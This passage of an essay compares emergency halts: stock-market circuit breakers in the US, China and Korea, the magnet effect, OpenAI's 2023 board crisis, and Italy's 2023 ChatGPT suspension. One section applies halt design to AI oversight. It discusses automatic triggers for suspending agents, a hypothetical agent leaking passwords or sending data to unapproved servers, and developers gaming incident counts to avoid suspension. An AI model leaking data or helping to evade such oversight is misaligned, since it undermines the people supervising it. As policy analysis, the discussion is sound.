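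Brady's task force concluded that exchanges should agree on halts beforehand, since the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A halt would give firms time to settle up and check that everyone could pay, and give bargain-hunters time to see how far prices had fallen. Publishing the rule would also remind large investors that they could not always sell, which might keep them from relying on strategies like portfolio insurance. The task force conceded that a halt traps people who need to sell, but argued that a violent market will stop by itself anyway, at a worse moment.

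### Resetting the trigger

The first American rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell by 250 points and for two hours if it fell by 400. In 1988 those were falls of 12% and 19%. The Dow kept rising, so a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, and by that October a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%.

On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the index hit the second trigger, 7.2% down, which closed the market for the day. This history comes from the exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found little sign that buyers had run out, and noted that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier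 days since 1945. The general view was that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early close may have added to the selling.

In April 1998 the exchanges set the halt thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% in 13 minutes, short of the 10% threshold, and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent. Under a much smaller rule, the Chicago futures exchange paused one contract for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m., close to when the slide ended. The timing doesn't prove that the pause ended the slide, but a very short pause may be enough when the sellers are mostly computers.

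Today's thresholds date from 2012 and use the S&P 500, a broader index. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day and not after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

### March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on four days out of eight trading days. It never reached 13%.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point | Close |
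|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts went smoothly. As each one became likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators, and kept it open until every share was trading again. The Chicago futures exchange halted trading manually when it heard the announcement on the call, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

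Rehearsals had helped. While preparing a 2019 test of how to reopen after a full-day closure, the exchanges found that their plans differed, and they settled on one procedure in March 2020. The steps are mechanical, like those for moving a bank's collateral, so an exchange can see at once whether a drill has worked.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed. But the group was judging its own system, since its members came from the exchanges and their industry regulator, and large trading firms advised them. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also found that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened just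 after reopening, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

None of these studies can show what would have happened without the halts. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on 15 March and announced new lending two days later, which could explain some of the calm. On three of the four days, the market closed below its level when the halt began. The halts probably did no harm and gave people some time, but there is little evidence that they changed where prices ended up.

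South Korea's exchange has more experience with trading halts. A fall of 8% lasting more than a minute sets off its first trigger and stops trading for 20 minutes, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). This happened on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). By 6 November the exchange had halted trading ten times that year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A halt does not remove investors' reasons for selling, and those who still had reasons to sell on 29 July did so.

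### China, January 2016

Chinese regulators drafted their rule after the share slump of summer 2015 and announced in December that it would start on the first trading day of 2016, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose or fell by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7% it would stop for the day. These were almost the same levels that had halted trading in New York in October 1997, and American exchanges had abandoned them within six months of that halt.

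On Monday 4 January the index's fall reached 5% at about 1:13 p.m. After the pause, it took seven minutes to reach 7%, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday the first pause came at 9:42 a.m., as SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016) reported. The market reopened for about two minutes and then closed for the day. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) put the day's total trading time at 14 minutes.

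That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the commission acknowledged that the halts had amplified the market's swings. The commission's spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

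The spokesman was partly right about the causes. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire that Friday, and the latest economic data were weak (Xie and Yiu, *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall*, 2016). Some analysts expected the shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares (Monash Lens, *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, 2017). The regulator reversed itself under heavy pressure, but it had also learned something in those four days and said what it was. Its original choice of thresholds was a worse decision than the reversal.

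### The magnet effect

The usual explanation for those minutes after each pause is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, which helps cause it.

Suppose the Chinese index closed yesterday at 100 and reopens after the first pause at 95. At 93 the market will shut until tomorrow. A trader who wants to sell can do so patiently over the afternoon, or dump everything now and accept a price 0.5 worse. If the market shuts before she has finished, she expects to lose 4 by tomorrow morning. With q as the chance of that happening, waiting costs her 4q on average, so she should dump her shares if

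4q > 0.5, which is the same as q > 12.5%.

When the index is at 97, q is perhaps 5%, so waiting costs 0.2 and she is right to wait. At 95, two points from a halt, q might be 25%. Waiting now costs 1, so she sells. Other small holders do the same, and their sales push the index to 94, where q is 50%. Larger holders, who would lose 1.5 by selling in a hurry, waited at 95. Waiting now costs them 2, so they sell too, and the index reaches 93. The market closes partly because the traders all expected it to, although each acted sensibly on the information available.

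If the same trader were in New York after the first halt, with the index at 93, the next trigger would be six points away and would stop trading for only 15 minutes. Avoiding that halt might be worth 0.3 to her, so it would not pay to hurry even if she were sure the halt was coming. The closure that could seriously hurt her would be 13 points away.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) used a model of investors who know the halt rule. In the model, as the price nears the trigger, it swings more sharply and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also found support for these predictions in market data. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a breaker tends to lower share prices. According to the 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt hurts people who trade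 to share risk but can help if the trading is mostly irrational speculation. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that China's halts made prices more volatile and slowed their adjustment to news.

The evidence from March 2020 is against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% triggers. The S&P 500 fell by at most 6.07% on 11 March, and it did not reach 13% on 16 March. In 2016, an SEC advisory panel had suggested raising the first trigger back to 10%, partly because of China's experience. The only person who served on both the panel and the working group no longer thought this was necessary.

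The American sample provides little evidence about the approach to a trigger, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after a night of bad news. The Chinese evidence is also thin, since it comes from two days in a week when investors had other reasons to sell. Both sets of results fit the arithmetic above, in which the pull is stronger when the halt is longer and the trigger is closer. If that arithmetic is right, the effect in the United States would be strongest near a 20% fall, which the market has not approached since the rule took its present form.

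### Automatic halts for AI systems

A share index makes an unusually good trigger because a computer recalculates it every second from public trades, and the companies in it cannot dispute the result. Even so, the MWCB Working Group worried that the S&P 500 had no fully independent backup calculation. In the password case, by contrast, the developer holds the logs, and people could argue for days about whether copying a password counts as harm.

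A body could choose cruder triggers that an outsider can check, such as an agent sending data to a server that is not on an approved list, or logs that stop arriving at an auditor. These would often cause false alarms, which is tolerable if the halt is short. With C at $2 million a day, a needless one-hour halt costs about $83,000. Frequent false alarms would still make customers resent the rule.

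Gaming would also take a different form, because a developer may control the number that triggers its own halt, while no single investor can hold up the S&P 500. Suppose a regulator suspends an agent for a day after three reported incidents in a month and for 90 days after five. A developer with four would have a strong incentive to classify the fifth as a routine bug. A rival could also send in false reports, which would cost much less than pushing down a whole stock market. The regulator would need reports from customers and auditors as well as developers, and it would have to make the penalty for hiding incidents larger than the cost of a suspension.

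Customers are more likely to behave like the Chinese traders. If a regulator limits a model on Friday and customers know that a full withdrawal may follow, they will run as many jobs as they can over the weekend, and so will anyone planning to misuse the model. The first stage should therefore block whatever people would rush to do, for instance by capping each customer's usage at the previous week's level. Spacing the stages widely would also help.

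Another option is a trigger that is harder to anticipate. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that basing halts on the size of price swings instead of the price itself weakens the magnet effect. The drawback is losing the benefits of a predictable rule. After 9 March, some members of the American task force doubted whether halts so early in the day made sense, but by the fourth halt they preferred to keep a rule that everybody understood.

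Automatic restarts are poorly suited to AI oversight. After a 15-minute halt, an exchange holds an auction in which buyers and sellers find a price at which they will trade. No comparable process will reveal whether an AI agent is still leaking passwords. An oversight body could instead make the halt start automatically, last 12 hours, and require a vote to extend. The 12 hours would give the body time to find and brief its directors.

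An automatic halt also has to cover every route to the same system. In March 2020, futures kept trading for a minute, so sellers could still use them. A developer leaves a much larger opening if it suspends its agent on its own website while a cloud company keeps selling access to the same model. Brady's argument for publishing the rule also applies to AI agents, since a hospital that knows its agent may stop without warning for 12 hours has a reason to keep a way of working without it.

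## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had agreed to leave the board. No court or shareholder had overruled them. But the directors could be lobbied, whereas investors have nobody to lobby when a formula halts trading.

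### Four votes out of six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. According to Farrow and Marantz's (2026) *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the directors had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success or even its survival. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out.

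Three directors left in 2023, which reduced the board to six. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair, held two of the seats. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes made a majority, so if Altman and Brockman opposed the dismissal, all four of the others had to support it.

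Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In October 2025 he gave sworn evidence for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. In the autumn of 2023 he and the three outsiders talked secretly for weeks. At their request he compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and sent it as a self-deleting message. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

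Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment. Altman learned of it on a video call at noon the next day. Brockman wrote that evening that Sutskever had told him about 20 minutes later, and had also told him that he had lost his own seat on the board.

Delaware, where the nonprofit was registered, gives directors some freedom to act without warning. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the state's Supreme Court let a board's sudden dismissal of its chief executive stand, partly because he had waited too long to object. It also held that directors need no advance notice of what they will discuss at a regular meeting. Special meetings usually do require notice, under each company's own rules. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's next board hired to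 review the dismissal, concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but its published summary does not discuss the notice rules.

### What the directors had ready

The directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday evening that she would be interim chief executive. She phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had committed about $13 billion.

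OpenAI (2023) gave one specific reason for the dismissal in its public announcement on Friday. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Staff could read the post before their meeting at two o'clock. The directors expected a "seamless transition", for which they had prepared a short statement, one meeting and an interim successor who had less than a day's notice. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

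### Five days

Brockman resigned on Friday, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Altman went home to San Francisco, where lawyers and public relations advisers joined him in person or by phone. Farrow and Marantz write that the advisers built a public case for his return while the board stayed silent. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

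By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. They planned to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that hiring OpenAI's staff, and matching their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them, would have cost about $25 billion.

OpenAI's directors looked for other ways to keep the organisation going. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the discussions ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

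Meanwhile, Murati worked to bring Altman back. Texts between them indicate that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati how the talks were going. "Sam this is very bad," she replied. By then Nadella had decided to announce that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

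Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. He threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

On Monday, employees sent the directors a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed that day, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

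Altman demanded that the directors who had dismissed him resign. On Tuesday he discussed possible replacements with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire reports that Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to competitors. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

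That night the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former technology chief at Facebook, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation of their allegations. But Altman himself had proposed this board in a text to Nadella, with Taylor running the investigation.

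### What the participants dispute

WilmerHale began its review in December 2023, conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm judged that the board's Friday statement accurately described the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

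Sutskever's testimony helps reconcile the board's "deliberative" process with WilmerHale's account of a hurried one. The directors had discussed Altman for weeks but had investigated very little. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people whose experiences he described. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials had made a similar mistake with the helicopter reading at Three Mile Island.

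The participants also disagree about whether safety had anything to do with the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. Yet Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Sutskever included the episode in his memo but later conceded that he knew of it only second-hand. Both accounts can be right, because a director could think a model safe and still lose confidence in a chief executive who misled colleagues about its review. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

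Murati's role is harder to settle. Toner testified that Murati's concerns were a significant factor in the decision. Murati stood by her criticisms under oath but described them as complaints about management. The lawsuit documents also call for some caution, because Musk's lawyers selected many of them to support his case. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026. The claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict did not decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

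### Would better preparation have changed the outcome?

A fuller statement of reasons would have helped at first. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the line about candour. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes how more explanations emerged over the weekend. Sutskever told employees that the dismissal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, and some of them inferred that Altman had been moving too fast. People who were undecided on Friday afternoon heard detailed arguments only from Altman's side.

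But the directors could not safely publish the 52-page memo. It relied on claims they had not checked, many of them from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and Altman might have sued. Murati's behaviour also suggests that giving reasons would not have been enough, since she had supplied much of the evidence and still campaigned to bring Altman back. The directors could have published a shorter account, such as two or three incidents confirmed by other witnesses, but they would have had to finish investigating before they dismissed Altman.

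An agreed successor would probably have made the most difference. The directors chose Murati but did not secure her public support. Toner testified that Murati was willing to be interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimised it, and said that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told the staff on Friday that she agreed with the decision, Altman's supporters would have had a much harder argument to make. The directors could have asked her whether she would do so before they signed anything. If she had refused, they would have learned on Thursday that they lacked a successor, while they could still wait. Every extra conversation increased the chance that Altman would hear of the plan, but the directors took much of that risk anyway by telling her on Thursday evening.

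OpenAI's directors gave way within days of dismissing Altman. A cooling-off rule barring them from reinstating a dismissed chief executive for 30 days would have bound only the board, whereas a trading halt stops both buyers and sellers. Employees could still have resigned and joined Microsoft, and little would have held them in place because California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The directors could also have left their seats to successors who would repeal the rule.

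An interim measure, such as putting Altman on paid leave for 30 days while outside lawyers investigated, might have worked better. Employees who liked him would have had a reason to stay, since he might soon be back, and the directors would not have had to prove their case on the first day. He could have spent the month campaigning against them, as Sutskever feared, but he campaigned from his house anyway after they fired him, and by then they had already committed themselves to a final decision.

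Nadella thought he should have had notice. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that a director ought to have contacted him, as the head of the largest investor. His reaction mattered because Microsoft's offer changed the choice facing every employee. Take an engineer whose OpenAI shares will be worth $2 million if the company holds together and nothing if most of her colleagues leave. Let q be the chance that they leave. Staying is worth 2(1 − q) million dollars on average. If the best offer from another company is worth $1.2 million, she should go only when

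2(1 − q) < 1.2, which is the same as q > 40%.

If Microsoft matches the full $2 million, an engineer is better off financially by leaving whenever q is above zero. An engineer who agreed with the board would still have had a financial reason to follow the others, as depositors at a sound bank do when they join a run. The figures are invented, and many employees also cared about Altman and their work. But the arithmetic suggests that the board needed above all to keep Microsoft from making that offer.

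A day's warning to Nadella would have helped only if the directors had also had a successor he trusted. He testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join competitors. If the directors had shown him a willing successor and a plan to keep Microsoft's products running, he would have had less reason to prepare a rescue. But he might also have warned Altman, whom he supported throughout the crisis, or put pressure on the directors before they voted. Calling him an hour before the announcement, after the directors had signed, would have reduced the risk of such pressure but left him little time to prepare.

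### Legal power and leverage

Some observers thought no procedure could have saved the decision. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, argued on the Sunday after the dismissal that Microsoft had the most leverage, although it had no seat on the board. Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models. The employees knew how to build those models, and investors had the money to build the next ones. The directors had the right to choose who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there.

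If the directors had kept Emmett Shear as interim CEO and most of the staff had left for Microsoft, Altman would have continued similar research at a company with shareholders and no nonprofit board above it. The directors' decision would have stood, but they would have lost the oversight it was meant to protect. The executives told them over the weekend that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but thought this was clearly not one.

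Still, the argument depends on employees carrying out their threat to leave. Signing a letter is easy, and only a handful of researchers had resigned by Monday. Many signers might have reconsidered once they had to choose between a job at Microsoft and a working OpenAI under a new chief executive. The directors also kept their legal power to the end. Four remained after Altman and Brockman lost their seats, so even without Sutskever the other three had a majority on Tuesday and could have refused to leave. Nobody can tell how many employees would then have gone, and the directors had no estimate of their own to compare with the letter.

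The board also could not extend its decision beyond OpenAI. A regulator that suspended an AI model could forbid other companies to offer it, so the model's developers could not escape the order by changing employers. OpenAI's board could only make its decision easier to accept, by securing a successor or by asking for less than a permanent dismissal.

Others think the reversal was right. Shear called it the "pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders" (Fortune, 2023). In June 2026 Murati told a conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal gives this view some support. The new board unanimously backed him after receiving the findings.

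That support is limited because the summary does not list the allegations WilmerHale tested or its conclusion on each, and because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under a settlement that Altman negotiated. Sutskever testified, however, that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Whether or not the reversal was wise, the directors did not hold their decision in the sense used here. They reinstated Altman before anyone had investigated him, because of what would happen if they did not, and published no reasons for changing their minds. American officials also reversed themselves over a weekend when Silicon Valley Bank failed, but they followed a procedure in an existing law and gave their reasons. By insisting on an inquiry, the OpenAI directors did keep the question of Altman's honesty open for a few more months.

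### What OpenAI changed

In March 2024 the board added three directors and gave Altman back his seat. One of the three was Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in November. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. OpenAI did not announce any procedure for dismissing a chief executive or choosing an interim one, although the five days had exposed weaknesses in how the board did both.

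Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a safety background. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

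The board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its four members, and its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. That September OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company managers had to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

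In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a minority stake and the right to appoint the corporation's directors. The safety committee remained part of the Foundation. The terms that Delaware's attorney general set for the restructuring protect the committee's power to halt releases and require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

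These terms give the committee a firmer legal footing than a company policy, which a later board could rewrite. Members who face pressure from investors also have somebody outside the company to turn to, which the directors of 2023 lacked. But the committee is not very separate from the business it oversees. According to Courthouse News, by May 2026 seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board, all except Kolter.

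The committee's decisions should be easier to hold than the dismissal was. Delaying a release costs money, but it does not remove a leader the staff are loyal to, and the committee can lift the delay once the company fixes the problem. Neither of the delays it has requested led to anything like the revolt of 2023. But the committee still relies on tests run by the company's staff, and the company still relies on investors for money. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance that the board would attempt another sudden dismissal. Managers plan releases in advance, so the committee usually has time to prepare for them. There was no such schedule for the breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that preceded OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

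## Italy's data protection authority and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country less than eight months before the company's directors dismissed Sam Altman. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It had no special powers over AI, but its own rules gave it a procedure for urgent cases.

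### One signature, then a vote

The Garante's board had four members in 2023, including its president, Pasquale Stanzione. The board normally decides at a meeting, but under its internal rules of June 2000 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2000), the president can take any measure the board could take if a case is too urgent for the board to meet in time. The board must then meet within 30 days and ratify the measure at the first opportunity. If it does not, the measure loses its effect from the moment the president adopted it.

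That is harsher than the expiry date in the password case, where the chair's order is still valid for its 72 hours even if it then lapses. An Italian order that the board rejects is treated as if it had never applied, so a company that had ignored it would presumably escape punishment. The president therefore has a strong reason to sound out his colleagues before he signs. The chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lacks that reason because his emergency decisions need no later vote. Italian board members who oppose the president can also defeat his order by doing nothing, since it stays in force only if the board votes for it.

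The 30 days limit only how long the president can act without his colleagues. Once they ratify a measure, the rule sets no end date for it.

### The halt

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later said the fault might also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and some payment card details. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the fault in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case.

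Stanzione signed the urgent order alone on Thursday 30 March. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which sets two machine translations of the order side by side, shows that he gave four main reasons: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, it had no suitable legal basis for collecting that data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nobody checked that users met the minimum age of 13 set in OpenAI's terms. The order did not mention the fault of 20 March, although AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Garante's announcement did.

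The order took effect when OpenAI received it. It temporarily barred the company from processing the personal data of people in Italy, under threat of criminal penalties, and gave it 20 days to respond. Stanzione did not tell OpenAI to close the website, but ChatGPT can hardly serve people without processing data about them, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It also told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

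OpenAI asked for a meeting on Monday 3 April, and the board questioned its senior managers by video two days later. On 6 and 7 April the company sent letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order. The board ratified the order on Saturday 8 April, nine days after Stanzione signed it. The Garante did not publish how each member voted.

This ratification was more substantive than the European Commission's endorsement of the Banco Popular sale, which took a few hours before dawn. The Garante's members had heard from the company before they voted, so they had information that Stanzione lacked when he signed. The halt was already in force, so the nine days they took to vote left no one less protected.

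### Nine conditions, with dates

On 11 April the board issued a second order (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). It set nine requirements for OpenAI, each with a deadline. Once OpenAI met the first seven, the halt would stop applying without another vote. The Garante announced these terms in a press release (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*), so OpenAI's users could read them too.

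| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public notice explaining how it uses personal data in training | 30 April | Published one on its website |
| 2. A way for anyone in Italy to object to such use | 30 April | Offered a form to people across Europe |
| 3. A way to correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
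| 4. A link to the notice before users register | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
| 5. A legal basis for training on users' data other than its contract with them | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| 6. A way for users to keep their own data out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. An age gate that excludes minors, using the age they declare | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent agreed |
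| 8. A plan for verifying users' ages | 31 May, in use by 30 September | Proposed options in May and chose a provider on 29 September |
| 9. A publicity campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper advertisements without prior agreement |

Legitimate interest is a GDPR ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. ChatGPT returned to Italy two days before the deadline, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. The halt had lasted 29 days, compared with 18 for the US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

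By publishing the conditions, the Garante gave OpenAI a reason to comply quickly. Suppose returning to a country is worth €5 million to a company and the necessary changes cost €3 million. If the company knows the changes will end the halt, it gains €2 million by making them at once. If it thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will respond with further demands, the changes are worth only €2.5 million on average, less than they cost, and the company would do better to wait or go to court.

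The list also limited what either side could ask for later. OpenAI had offered some measures before the board drew up its conditions, and the board let the company decide how to meet some of them. The Garante accepted an age gate that let in teenagers who claimed to have a parent's permission, and an unfinished correction system. But OpenAI also made changes it had not offered at launch. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that the company applied them across Europe. The Garante held its decision in the sense used here, because it changed the order by a board vote and stated its reasons.

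Another advantage of most of the first seven conditions was that anyone could check them by opening the website. Proving that a model will not leak passwords would be much harder. An AI regulator could still copy the method by asking for things an outsider can see, such as a list of approved servers or auditor access to the logs.

OpenAI was slower to meet the two conditions that fell due after ChatGPT had returned. On 15 May it ran advertisements in two newspapers, one of which also published an interview with Mira Murati. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it in advance. In June the Garante judged the company's new proposals inadequate. These two tasks were harder than posting a privacy notice, but OpenAI also had less reason to hurry once its Italian users were back. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent action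 but pursued a fine instead.

In a roughly comparable case in June 2024, the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The pause lasted almost a year, partly because the regulator asked Europe's data protection authorities for a joint opinion on the law. Meta improved its safeguards in that time, so the slower process may have achieved more. Italy's conditions mainly helped OpenAI know when the halt would end.

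### The critics' case

Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, objected that Stanzione had signed alone and never explained why the matter was so urgent. Benedetto (2023) quoted his comments in a discussion on a mailing list run by Nexa, a research centre in Turin. The dates support his objection, since ChatGPT had been public for four months with no age check and the fault was ten days old. The board could also organise a video meeting with OpenAI within days of being asked. Stanzione's main justification in the order was that children under 13 could receive answers unsuited to their development. That was a reason to act, but it had been true since the launch. The board's vote on 8 April resolved much of the problem, because the order no longer depended on the president's judgement alone.

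Blengino's point about urgency is stronger than the complaint that the evidence was thin. The Garante relied on press coverage and its own check of the service, but anyone could confirm that the site did not verify users' ages. OpenAI's legal basis was a harder question, and Stanzione answered it before the company could reply. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, whose author had questioned the size of the later fine, still described OpenAI's violation of the rules at launch as difficult to dispute. In terms of the password case, the probability of a breach was high, but nobody had estimated the harm each extra day would cause.

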